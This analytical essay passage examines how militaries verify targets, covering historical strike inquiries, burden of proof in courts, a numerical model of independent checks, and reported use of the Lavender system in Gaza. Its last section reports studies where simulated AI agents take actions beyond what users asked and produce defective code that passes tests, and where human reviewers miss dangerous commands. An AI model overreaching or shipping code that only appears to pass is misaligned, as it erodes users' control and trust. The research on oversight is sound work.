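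This would be much easier to prove, but it still requires a person to accuse. The analyst who noticed the change in 2019 at least recorded it, and would make little sense as a defendant. The case looks stronger against anyone who later reviewed the building, saw what it had become and left the entry unchanged. The officers who produced the coordinates could also be accused because, according to Just Security, American doctrine requires them to use current data and not simply accept a database label. They could reply that the DIA's entry was official, that they had no access to the 2019 note, and that their commanders wanted the list quickly.

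Convicting a commander for skipping the formal vetting would be harder, because doctrine calls that step optional and it isn't obviously a duty. Article 92 also applies only to service members, so prosecutors couldn't use it against a civilian analyst at the DIA or a contractor who designed the screen. And each person in the chain could say, perhaps sincerely, that checking the building was somebody else's job.

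## How earlier inquiries and courts judged military checks

The seven cases below long predate Minab. In them, five inquiries and two courts examined attacks by American, Dutch and Russian-backed forces to work out who should have checked the target and what they should have found. Few of the attackers used software that classified targets, but nearly all relied on a classification or estimate from someone else.

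### USS Vincennes: the right data on the screen

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later the ship shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had told Captain Will Rogers that an F-14 fighter was descending towards them and ignoring their radio warnings.

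The Navy's investigators, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared this with tapes from Aegis, the ship's combat system. The tapes showed that the aircraft climbed steadily and sent no military identification code. One operator had reported such a code, but it probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because he had left his equipment set to receive signals from there. The investigators thought stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort the data unconsciously.

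The crew did make some checks. A sailor looked for the flight in a timetable and missed it. The ship sent repeated warnings, and the crew took the lack of a reply as a bad sign, though an airline pilot busy with air traffic control might not have realised the warnings were for him. Someone also told Rogers that the aircraft might be commercial. But nobody had him compare the reported descent with the altitude Aegis was recording, which would have taken seconds. Rogers had a little under four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The large screens in front of him didn't show altitude, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later suggested adding it.

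In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) names automation bias as a primary cause and writes that Aegis mislabelled the airliner with a fighter's icon. That description doesn't fit the Navy's account well, in which the recorded data were right and people misread and misreported them. People can still trust a wrong label more once it is on a shared display, whoever put it there. But the crew would have done better to trust the machine's altitude figure than each other's reports.

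The Pentagon punished nobody. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability.

### The Chinese embassy: many reviews with the same gap

On 7 May 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with five guided bombs, killing three people. The crew had coordinates for what they believed was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency, which stood about 300 metres away. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that July that CIA officers had known the headquarters' street address and estimated its position from the numbering of buildings on parallel streets. He conceded that this method was unsuitable for aiming bombs.

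Reviewers at several levels then approved the target. They looked at satellite images, on which nothing marked the building as an embassy, and checked the site against databases of places not to bomb. These still listed the embassy's old address, although it had moved in 1996. Thomas Pickering, the diplomat who explained the bombing to the Chinese government, described part of the review as circular, because staff had validated the target against data that came from its original nomination. A phone call to an American diplomat who had visited the new embassy would have helped, but adding reviewers who used the same databases would not have.

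One intelligence officer did suspect that the procurement agency was in a different building and telephoned colleagues about it, but nobody stopped the mission.

In 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six other people over the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The committee that reviewed NATO's campaign for the Yugoslavia tribunal thought it wrong to blame the aircrew or to prosecute senior leaders, because officials of another agency had given them wrong information. This reasoning resembles Quéguiner's view of unreliable intelligence, and both run into the same difficulty when a program supplies the information.

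### Kunduz and Kabul: evidence that seemed to fit

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired for about half an hour on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing at least 42 people. Afghan forces had asked for an attack on an intelligence headquarters some 400 metres away that the Taliban had seized. According to a US Central Command investigation published in 2016, the crew had left in a hurry, without a full briefing or the list of protected sites, and some of their communications equipment had failed on the way. They entered the correct coordinates, but the aircraft had moved away to avoid a missile, which threw off its sensors and put the crosshairs on an open field. The crew then searched for a building that matched the description they had heard over the radio, and settled on the hospital.

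The crew and their headquarters could still have caught the error. When the aircraft returned to its original orbit, the coordinates led the sensors to the right building, but the crew stayed with the one they had chosen. Just before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters, where staff had the list of protected sites but didn't notice the match. The commander on the ground who authorised the attack could see neither building.

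The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, with measures such as reprimands and removal from command. It accepted that some of them had broken the law of armed conflict, but brought no criminal charges, because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Médecins Sans Frontières asked for an independent international inquiry, but the American and Afghan governments didn't agree to one.

The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021 came three days after a suicide bombing at the city's airport. Analysts had intelligence that another attacker would use a white Toyota Corolla, and they followed one by drone for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. When he loaded water containers into the car, the analysts mistook them for explosives. The missile killed Ahmadi and nine members of his family, including seven children.

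Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, found no breach of the law. He blamed errors in execution, poor communication and *confirmation bias*, the tendency to interpret new information as support for existing beliefs. A child was visible on the video about two minutes before the launch, though Said thought a viewer could easily have missed it. He recommended procedures to counter the bias, such as having someone challenge the team's assumptions. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted advice that nobody should be punished.

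The analysts watched Ahmadi for eight hours, but most of what they saw him do could have fit either an attacker or an aid worker. Nobody had the job of asking what an innocent driver would have done differently.

In a *New York Times* investigation reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*, Azmat Khan repeatedly found the same bias in the Pentagon's confidential assessments of air strikes in Iraq and Syria. For example, analysts assumed that rescuers running towards a fresh bomb site were fighters.

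### Hawija: approving a target from another state's intelligence

On the night of 2 to 3 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car bomb factory in the Iraqi city of Hawija. The explosives inside caused a second, far larger blast that wrecked the surrounding area. The Dutch government says at least 70 civilians died, while the peace organisation PAX counts at least 85.

American staff had found and developed the target in Hawija. Dutch approval was up to the "red card holder", an officer who could refuse an attack on the Netherlands' behalf. Two officers shared this role at the coalition's air operations centre in Qatar. They are the closest precedent for someone who must approve an AI recommendation but cannot inspect the evidence behind it. A Dutch commission of inquiry, the Commissie van onderzoek wapeninzet Hawija (2025), reconstructed what they knew.

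The formal request reached them on 31 May. By then American intelligence agencies, a coalition working group, two target boards and several commanders had approved the target. The material described a purely military site in an industrial area. It mentioned about six detections of homemade explosives, each based on a few minutes of observation, but gave no quantities.

The officers also received a collateral damage estimate, a calculation of the probable harm to civilians from a strike. The coalition's limit for expected civilian deaths was zero. Planners had first proposed five 500-pound bombs, which put the strike in too high a risk category. They switched to one 500-pound bomb and five lighter ones, and the new estimate was one death (a guard) by day and none at night.

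The method behind this estimate didn't count secondary explosions, so the forecast of zero covered only the Dutch bombs, at a site where people packed vehicles with explosives. Under American doctrine, the commander was supposed to consider the danger of secondary explosions, but the doctrine didn't provide a number for it.

The Dutch officers also could not see a CIA comment that was restricted to members of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries. Four human sources had confirmed to the agency that the site was a car-bomb factory, but the agency noted in the comment "the potential for collateral damage based on the adjacent residential neighbourhood". One of the red card holders told the commission that there had been no residential area within a few hundred metres. A pilot said he hadn't known exactly where the housing was.

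The commission rejected the suggestion that the Americans had deliberately withheld a warning. The planners may have considered the CIA's comment when they chose lighter bombs, but the commission found no clear evidence that they did.

The Dutch approvers used knowledge that wasn't in the estimate to change the time of the attack. The first plan set it for nine in the evening, when people in Hawija go outside to cool down. One officer also recalled that people would walk home from a mosque through the industrial area. The Dutch officers refused to attack at that hour. The American planner resisted at first, because a later attack meant rearranging a tanker aircraft, but then moved the attack to two minutes before midnight.

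The later hour protected people in the streets but not those asleep nearby. The commission found it very plausible that displaced families were living in the industrial zone, and thought a well-prepared detachment would have known that people live and work in such zones. The Dutch had neither an intelligence officer nor a lawyer at the centre, although the Americans had recommended both posts and Denmark had filled them. The Dutch detachment's commander left the assessment to his red card holder and relied entirely on American information about the strike. According to Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025), the Dutch military had foreseen the problem of depending on others' intelligence and had written doctrine about it in late 2014, but hadn't changed its practice.

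More access might not have prevented the disaster. Central Command's representatives told the commission that they had no information about such a large store of explosives, and that Hawija was an outlier in decades of strikes on bomb factories. An Iraqi who had commanded operations in a neighbouring province and later became defence minister said he would have approved the attack even if he had foreseen the result.

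These points are fair about the missing CIA comment, which concerned the neighbourhood and didn't mention how much explosive was in the factory, but they are weaker as a defence of the approval. The Dutch officers could have asked how much explosive the factory held and what would happen if all of it went off, without seeing any secret sources. The commission found no sign that anyone had estimated the quantity beforehand, and nobody had systematically evaluated earlier strikes on such sites. An honest answer would therefore have been that nobody knew, which means the estimate of zero deaths didn't deserve much trust. An approver who can't inspect an AI model can still ask what its estimate leaves out.

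Hawija also differs from the other cases because the attackers had classified the target correctly. Even the most careful check of the label would have found no error.

The Dutch carried out further strikes based on other countries' intelligence. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Investigation into suspected civilian casualties* acknowledges that a supposed Islamic State headquarters they attacked in Mosul in September 2015 turned out to be a family home. In March 2016 they relied on American intelligence to bomb a building at the University of Mosul and killed seven civilians, according to Just Security's *The Netherlands Sets New Path for Investigating Evidence of Civilian Harm*.

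No individual was punished for the approval in Hawija. The Dutch government kept its role secret until journalists revealed it in 2019, and later spent 4.5 million euros on local projects instead of compensating victims individually. It apologised in 2025. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Nederlandse wapeninzet 2-3 juni 2015 Hawija, Irak* (2026), a letter from the defence minister to parliament, reports that the minister repeated the apology in Hawija that January, but maintains that the attack was lawful.

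### Chora: a state that couldn't explain its decision

A Dutch court judged an earlier attack more strictly. In June 2007 Taliban fighters advanced on Dutch and Afghan positions in the Chora valley in Afghanistan. In the early hours of 17 June, after the fighting had eased, Dutch forces had a walled family compound bombed three times within 33 minutes. Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented survivors and relatives, counts at least 15 dead.

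The survivors sued the state, and the Hague District Court gave its judgment on 23 November 2022. According to the Lieber Institute's *Dutch Judgment on IHL Compliance in Chora District, Afghanistan* (2022), the case was unusual because the judges applied domestic tort law but had to decide whether soldiers had broken the law of armed conflict. Bamnios's teaching case, *The Netherlands, Fighting in the Chora District (Afghanistan)*, includes an unofficial translation of the judgment.

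The court asked whether a reasonable commander could have classified the compound as a military objective on the information then available. A mission report described an "enemy firing position" in the compound. But the state could establish only that a map had shown enemy units in the area about 20 hours before the bombing, and that Dutch troops had come under fire from that direction about 15 hours before it. Neither fact showed that the gunmen were inside the compound. The Taliban were also moving past it towards the Dutch base, so whoever had fired could have left by the time of the bombing. One survivor had told a journalist that fighters stayed for only a few minutes. The judges saw no evidence that anyone had verified the assumption that the compound was a fighting position.

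The state conceded that it would have needed more recent information. It argued that such information had probably existed, perhaps as a report that Taliban commanders were hiding in the compound, and that soldiers hadn't recorded every message. The court found this too vague because the state didn't claim to know that the report existed, couldn't say when it might have arrived, and didn't argue that secrecy prevented it from saying more. Since the Dutch had deliberately bombed a home hours after the fighting subsided, the state had to explain as precisely as possible why they thought the home was a military objective.

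The judges ruled that the bombing was unlawful because it breached the rule of distinction, and ordered the state to pay damages. Because the state hadn't answered the claim properly, they had to assume that the commander lacked sufficient information. They took care not to find that he actually lacked it or that the compound was civilian, and they left the separate complaint about precautions undecided. The judgment is therefore strong authority on who must explain a classification, but only indirect authority on the duty to verify under Article 57.

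The state announced on 3 February 2023 that it wouldn't appeal, according to Just Security's *Dutch Court, Applying IHL, Delivers Civil Judgment for Victims*. The Dutch Ministry of Defence accepts on its website that it couldn't sufficiently show that the target was legitimate. It still says people shot at Dutch soldiers from the compound, which the court said the evidence didn't establish.

### Flight MH17: no sign of any verification

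On 17 July 2014 a Buk missile fired from territory held by Russian-backed separatists brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Ukraine and the Netherlands brought the case to the European Court of Human Rights, whose Grand Chamber ruled against Russia on 9 July 2025.

The judges thought the crew had fired intentionally, most likely because they mistook the aircraft for a military one. The judges didn't need to decide whether a Russian soldier or a separatist had launched the missile, because they held Russia responsible for the actions of both. They ruled that Russia had violated the right to life, in part because they found no measures to verify that the target was military.

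This places the failure before the missile was fired. A Buk launcher can shoot using its own radar, but it normally works with a separate radar and a command vehicle that give its crew a fuller picture of the sky. Airliners were still crossing the region at high altitude. Anyone who sends such a launcher out alone has to give the crew another way to recognise an airliner, or tell them not to fire at aircraft they can't identify. Likewise, an army that gives an approver only a label has to provide a way to test it, or tell the approver not to approve strikes based on labels they can't test.

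Grand Chamber judgments are final, so Russia can't appeal this one. Russia had left the Council of Europe in 2022, took no part in the later proceedings and rejects the ruling. The council of the UN's aviation agency also held Russia responsible, and Russia's appeal against that decision is still before the International Court of Justice. No court has convicted a member of the crew that fired, but in 2022 a Dutch criminal court sentenced three men in their absence to life imprisonment for helping to deploy the launcher. The court held that mistaking the airliner for a military aircraft would not excuse them, since they had no right to take part in the fighting.

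### Who must prove that a check took place?

The same missing record can help a soldier in one forum and defeat a state in another.

| Forum | Who has to show what | Likely effect of a missing record |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal trial | The prosecutor must prove guilt | The accused benefits |
| Civil claim, as in Chora | Claimants set out their case, and the state must answer it concretely | The state may lose |
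| European Court of Human Rights | The applicant must prove its case, but judges may draw conclusions from a state's silence | The state may lose |
| An army's own inquiry | Often nobody in particular | The complaint may go no further |

The journalist Azmat Khan obtained 1,311 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties. Officials had judged 216 of the reports credible, meaning that the strike had more likely than not harmed civilians. They often dismissed the others because they found no record of a strike at that time and place, or because video showed no bodies in the rubble. The footage was often too short to show whether civilians had been harmed. Investigators had interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two cases.

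There is a good argument for making a state explain why it chose a target, at least when it had time to choose. If a missing record always protects an army, the army gains by keeping poor records. The survivors in Chora had no access to Dutch radio traffic or intelligence reports, so requiring them to prove that Dutch forces had made no check would have ended their case immediately. The Dutch state chose the target and could have recorded its reasons.

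The strongest objection is that people in battle do things they don't write down. A commander in Chora may have received a good report by radio that nobody could prove 15 years later. A strict rule could also make soldiers spend time on paperwork that they should spend looking at the target. The Hague court partly answered this objection by stressing how desperate the battle had been and demanding a precise explanation for a deliberate bombing after a lull. The judges might reasonably expect less of a platoon returning fire.

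Memories of a check are less reliable than a record of it. When the Hawija commission asked which Dutch officer had attended the working group of 28 May 2015, each of the three officers who might have attended named someone else. The commission also could not establish how long anyone had watched the factory or whether they had watched the surrounding streets.

Official accounts can also describe checks that nobody made. The Dutch defence minister told parliament in 2020 that the red card holder had consulted a legal adviser and that experts had made an additional assessment of possible secondary explosions. The commission found that no lawyer had taken part in the decision, and it found no trace of the expert assessment. The red card holders thought "experts" might refer to them, but said they had not assessed that risk. The claim about the lawyer came from a briefing a week after the strike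 and appeared again in an internal report in 2016. Officials repeated it without checking, much as the reviewers in the Belgrade case relied on an old address.

The ministry had also told the commission that footage from a Dutch flight over Hawija the next morning had been overwritten. Staff found the footage in March 2025, two months after the commission's report came out. A second commission established that it had been in two military archives all along. According to the Dutch Ministry of Defence, this commission found no intent to hide the footage and blamed misunderstandings, staff changes and poor organisation. A state may therefore say that a record doesn't exist when it has only failed to find it.

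After the Hawija strike, the Dutch detachment commander answered "no" to a question on his report form about suspected civilian casualties, because he had no hard evidence. The first commission thought he should have reported the suspicion. A later three-person panel cleared him. It noted that he had telephoned the ministry within hours to say that civilians might have died, and that Dutch officers normally put only established facts on the form. Only one of more than 500 such reports mentioned a suspicion. Recording only established facts made the form almost useless for finding mistakes.

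A useful record of an approval would therefore state what information the approver looked at, how old it was, what remained uncertain and why they went ahead. Software can easily store much of this, including the exact screen the approver saw. In the Vincennes case, the automatic recording let investigators discover that the crew's sincere reports were wrong. A log can prove that someone opened an image, but not that they studied it. Still, an army that chooses not to keep such a log when its system easily could has a much weaker excuse than the soldiers in Chora.

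### Institutional failure and individual fault

None of the five inquiries led to a criminal conviction. The United States punished nobody for the Vincennes or Kabul, and used dismissal, reprimands and other internal measures for Belgrade and Kunduz. None of the 1,311 assessments in Khan's records contained a finding of wrongdoing or disciplinary action, and only one identified a possible violation of the rules of engagement. Officials recommended a full investigation in fewer than 12% of the credible cases, or at most about 25 strikes.

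There is a good case for this restraint. The people closest to the attack often had the least chance of discovering the error. The bomber crew over Belgrade couldn't have known that the coordinates belonged to an embassy, and punishing them wouldn't have corrected the databases. Fear of punishment can also discourage people from reporting mistakes, which is why airlines often protect pilots who report their own errors. Captain Bill Urban, a Central Command spokesman, told the *Times* that an honest mistake made on the best available information isn't in itself a cause for discipline. Crootof, a severe critic of the Pentagon, agrees that nobody should face criminal liability for a wartime act unless they acted wilfully.

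The case against blaming the system is that the institution often neither changes nor pays compensation. A duty to verify means little if neither the individual nor the institution suffers any consequence for ignoring it. Khan found that the command that approved a strike was often also responsible for investigating it, and that the files rarely identified root causes or lessons and recorded fewer than a dozen condolence payments. According to Crootof, the Pentagon did adopt a plan to reduce civilian harm after the Kabul strike and hired about 166 people to carry it out, before the cuts under Pete Hegseth.

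Because victims seldom have a legal remedy, Crootof proposes new mechanisms that would compensate them without requiring proof of guilt and give armies a reason to prevent the next accident. In the Chora judgment, survivors similarly won damages without having to show that any particular officer had committed a crime. But they could sue in a state that accepted its own courts' ruling, which many victims of air strikes cannot do.

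Compensation alone isn't enough, because a rich army could treat it as a cost of working quickly. Individuals should still face discipline for skipping a check that was clearly their responsibility and that they could have made, whatever the target turned out to be.

This standard often places responsibility on someone more senior than the approver. In Hawija, it would be unfair to blame the red card holders for intelligence they weren't allowed to see. But somebody in The Hague decided to send them without an intelligence officer or a lawyer, although Dutch doctrine already recognised that relying on allied intelligence would be a problem. Calling the result an institutional failure is accurate, but it can hide that identifiable people made that decision and had months to consider it instead of two days.

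## Which checks add information

An independent check uses information or reasoning that the system has not already used. The reviewers of the Belgrade target had no such check, because their databases all listed the embassy's old address.

In an invented example, an army runs a system over the records of 1,000,000 people, of whom 2%, or 20,000, are fighters. The system flags 90% of the fighters and 1% of the civilians. It therefore flags 18,000 fighters and 9,800 civilians, so about 65% of the 27,800 flags are right.

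The proportion of fighters among everyone examined, called the *base rate*, is low here. There are 49 civilians for every fighter, so even 1% of the civilians is thousands of people.

An approver who accepts every flag will approve strikes on 9,800 civilians. Depending on the check used, the approver would identify most of these civilians or almost none.

### Why wrong flags look right

Let $a$ be the proportion of flagged fighters who pass a check, and $b$ the proportion of flagged civilians who pass it. Then

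$$\frac{\text{fighters}}{\text{civilians}}\ \text{after the check} = \frac{\text{fighters}}{\text{civilians}}\ \text{before it} \times \frac{a}{b}$$

If fighters and civilians pass equally often, $a/b$ is 1 and the check adds no information. Both proportions concern only people the system has already flagged. Suppose the system only flags people who often change phones, and the reviewer then confirms that a man often changes phones. That check might separate fighters from civilians fairly well among the general public, but everyone the system has flagged will pass it.

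Re-reading the system's own data therefore tends to confirm its answer, but it can add information when an analyst notices something the system missed. For example, the system may have counted a man's calls to a known fighter, and an analyst who listens to the recordings may hear two cousins planning a wedding. Wolf doubts, however, that a reviewer could retrace the whole path from data to flag in the time that military operations usually allow.

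Wolf thinks reviewers are more likely to apply a "human plausibility test", in which they look at the proposed target and perhaps some of the data and ask, "Does this look right?" How well this works probably depends on the reviewers' time, training and working hours, and on how understandable the system is.

The test also has a problem that more time or training won't fix. The system picked these 9,800 civilians out of 980,000 because their records resemble those of fighters. Lavender does this by starting from a few confirmed militants and scoring everyone else in Gaza by statistical likeness to them, according to *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026). The rest of the population is unlabelled, so a system of this kind has no confirmed civilians to learn from. Because it flags people for resembling fighters, its wrong flags will usually look plausible.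 A plausibility test can still catch an absurd error, such as a flag on a six-year-old.

A second source can mislead in a different way. If another database also lists the man as a fighter, the approver may feel reassured, but someone may have copied that entry from the first. Two sources can also share an error when neither copied the other. Human Rights Watch (2024) warns that a mobile phone is a poor proxy for a person, particularly in a war, when people may suddenly change numbers or devices. Suppose one program classifies a man from his phone's call history, and another tracks the same phone to find out when he is home. If he has given the phone to his brother, the second program will correctly report that the phone has arrived at a house, and the two programs will seem to agree about the man even though he is somewhere else.

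The approver can avoid counting the same information twice by asking where each source got it. If two sources both got their information from the same phone, they count as one source.

In the remaining kind of human check that Wolf describes, the reviewer applies a feature that the system hasn't used. Wolf's example is the reported practice of confirming that a person flagged by Lavender was male.

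### What each check buys

Suppose that in the invented example, half of the wrongly flagged civilians are women and none of the fighters are. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each flag removes all the women from the list. The army then chooses between two further checks, each taking ten minutes per person. Re-reading the same data catches 10% of the remaining errors. An independent check, such as asking a source who knows the neighbourhood, catches 80% but wrongly rejects 5% of the fighters.

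| Stage | Fighters still on the list | Civilians still on the list | Share of flags that are right | Staff time for this stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system's flags | 18,000 | 9,800 | 65% | None |
| After removing women | 18,000 | 4,900 | 79% | 154 hours |
| Then re-reading the same data | 18,000 | 4,410 | 80% | 3,800 hours |
| Or making the independent check instead | 17,100 | 980 | 95% | 3,800 hours |

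The 20-second check takes 19 people about one working day and removes half of the errors. It also saves more time than it takes, because 4,900 fewer people then need a ten-minute check, a reduction of more than 800 hours. Spending another 20 seconds to confirm that the remaining people are men would remove nobody else.

The checks in the last two rows take the same amount of time, but re-reading spares 490 civilians, at nearly eight hours of work each, while the independent check spares 3,920, at about one hour each. An army could therefore truthfully report that its reviewers spend ten minutes on every target even if they remove only a tenth of the errors that reach them.

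The independent check's 3,800 hours of work would take 100 people nearly five working days, and the check would cause the army to miss 900 fighters. Both count against it when an army decides whether it is feasible. But in this example the army spares more than four civilians for each fighter it misses, and it may find some of those fighters later by other means. An army would need a very good reason for urgency to justify skipping the check.

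These results depend on the check being independent. Suppose that for half of the 4,900 civilians, the neighbourhood source only repeated what he had heard from the army's own officers, and so could never contradict the flag. With everything else unchanged, the check would catch 1,960 civilians instead of 3,920, and the final list would be 85% right instead of 95%. The confirmations on the approver's screen would look the same in both cases.

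### One per cent of what?

In the example, the false positive rate is 1%, and 35% of flags are wrong. These two measures are easy to mix up. Wolf defines the "rate of false positives" as the false positive rate, but uses the term for the share of flags that are wrong in numerical examples.

An approver who takes "1%" to mean the share of flags that are wrong will expect 278 civilians among the 27,800 people on the list, when there are actually 9,800. That approver will also have little reason to check any of the recommendations closely.

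The same confusion can distort how people decide which checks are worth making. In Wolf's example, where 1% of flags are wrong, halving the errors spares only five civilians for every 1,000 people flagged. If the 1% is a false positive rate, as in the invented example, halving the errors spares 176. A staff officer who mistakes the false positive rate for the share of flags that are wrong will underestimate the benefit by a factor of about 35.

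### Lavender and the 20-second check

The best-known account of a check of this kind concerns the reported use of Lavender in Gaza. It comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), the +972 Magazine investigation that Wolf's illustration is based on. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI-generated targets. Four of them said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, most of them junior.

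According to the officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of these people by hand and found that Lavender had classified 90% of them correctly. After this check, about two weeks into the war, the army allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence. For suspected junior militants, the only remaining check on the classification was that the person was male. One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he spent 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and had "zero added value as a human". In a later +972 Magazine podcast, *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham said that confirming the person was male remained the only check of its kind for many months, apart from the estimate of civilian casualties.

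The check did use new information, because B. described listening to whether the voice was a man's or a woman's. The army assumed that a woman on the list was a mistake, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. But B. also said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man. A voice check could reveal that the target's wife now had the phone, but not that his brother did. If B. is right, the army's one independent check could not catch the most common error and detected none of the wrongly marked men.

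Some of the officers defended the practice. One argued that only senior commanders were worth an intelligence officer's time, and that the army had to accept the margin of error for junior militants. This assumes the suspect is a junior militant, but the check is meant to find out whether he is a militant at all.

In his defence, B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a fair objection to plausibility tests, since a grieving officer may find every suspect plausible. It is a weaker objection to a check that supplies a new fact, such as a record showing that the suspect drives an ambulance.

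### Was it really 90% right?

A sample of several hundred is large enough to keep chance errors small. In a sample of 300 people, the true figure would probably lie within three or four percentage points of 90%. The greater danger is that the people who checked the sample made the same mistakes as the system.

One source told Abraham that the training data had included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom the source didn't consider militants. Working for that ministry doesn't by itself make someone a lawful target. The check of the sample reportedly tested whether people were affiliated with Hamas. If the checkers also defined affiliation loosely, they would have counted a ministry clerk as a correct flag, and the 90% agreement would have been between a system and checkers that shared the same error.

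B. also said that the army lowered the threshold score on days when it ran out of targets, and that when it used a broader definition of a Hamas operative, the system began to list police officers and civil defence workers. The 90% figure would not apply to a list that the army had lengthened in these ways.

### What the Israeli military disputes

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject Abraham's account. In a statement last updated in October 2026, they describe Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence (IDF, 2024). They say that staff regularly update it and verify its data, and that a person's presence in it "cannot be solely relied upon" to identify him as a target. Under the procedure they describe, an analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification, and an operational commander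 decides whether to strike. In a response to the Guardian, the IDF also denied using any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist.

That denial is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 lecture by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. According to Human Rights Watch, he described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that rated people by their suspected association with militant groups. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. The lecture is good evidence that such a tool existed, but because it took place before the war, it can't show how officers used the tool in October 2023.

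The rest of the dispute is largely about practice. The IDF describes what its rules require, while Abraham's sources describe what they and their colleagues did. Both accounts could be accurate if officers didn't follow the rules, although the sources say the army approved what they did. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders can't fully judge the reported claims without access to the IDF's systems.

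The test for copied sources also applies to the published evidence. Common Dreams repeated B.'s description of the check, but it was quoting +972, so its article doesn't confirm the description. Abraham says the New York Times later confirmed another part of the story, that officers could knowingly kill up to 20 civilians in a strike on a suspected junior militant. This makes the account more credible overall, but it doesn't establish how long anyone looked at a target.

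Even the IDF's own description doesn't make clear how independent its checks are. For Habsora, a related system that suggests buildings, the statement calls for analysts to examine each suggestion "independently", using the sources behind it and additional information "to the extent additional sources are relevant". "Independently" here seems to mean that analysts form their own view, which they could do by carefully re-reading the sources the system had already used. Whether this review would catch many errors depends on how often analysts look for other information, which the statement doesn't specify.

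### If the report is right

If 10% of the 37,000 marked people were not militants, the list contained 3,700 civilians. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, so the false positive rate would have been about 0.16%. The army could have said truthfully that its system had not marked more than 99.8% of civilians, even though one in ten of its recommendations was wrong.

Checking all 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. If half of the 3,700 civilians had been women, as in the invented example, the check would have left 1,850 civilian men on the list. If most of the errors had come from phones passed between men, it would have left many more.

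Checking each person for ten minutes would have taken about 6,200 hours, or two working weeks for 77 people. At the success rate assumed in the example, an independent check would have removed 2,960 of the civilians from the list, or about one for every two hours of work. These figures are not estimates of lives saved, because the army didn't attack everyone on the list and the list's length changed with the threshold. On the other hand, the sources said the army usually attacked people on the list at home. If a targeted man was a civilian, the strike endangered his whole household with no fighter in the house to weigh against that harm.

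Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that when people approve targets in seconds, their approval reveals very little about who is being killed. The invented example only partly supports this, since a 20-second check removed half of the errors. The reported check was inadequate mainly because it could not distinguish a fighter from another man.

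It is less clear that the army had a better check. The IDF lists captured documents, human informants and aerial imagery among its sources, and any of these could contradict a flag based on phone records, unless someone had already fed the same material into the system. But B. said Israel hadn't routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, so it may have had little other information on many of the men it marked. In those cases, reviewing the same data for longer wouldn't have helped. The army would have had to collect new information, for instance by watching the man's house, or leave him off the list.

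## What human reviewers catch and miss

A check that could expose an error helps only if the reviewer notices the error. Researchers measure how often reviewers do so by showing people wrong recommendations and counting how many they reject.

### Approving the actions of AI agents

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks by running commands, sending messages or changing files. Many ask for permission before a risky step, so a user may approve dozens of their recommendations in an afternoon.

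Users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the requests were harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these results when it announced that an automated check would replace most such requests by default, so it had an interest in human review looking weak. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. But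 even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half.

Many users stop reviewing. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do.

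People without a technical background do somewhat better on everyday actions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on actions one at a time approved 40% of those seven. They approved a call to the airport 88% of the time, but a public post about the user's travels 21%. Some participants probably welcomed the extra help, so not every approval was a mistake.

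Another group in the same study first wrote rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They mostly chose "ask me", which postponed the decision, and then approved 67% of the overreaching actions that the assistant asked about.

Reviewers find some errors only if they look for them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 programmers worked with an agent whose code sometimes contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. The researchers had warned them that passing the tests didn't guarantee correct code, but in the first round the programmers fixed only 10 of 36 such defects. When they missed a defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five 79% of the time. An approver's sincere statement that they checked and felt sure is therefore weak evidence that the check worked.

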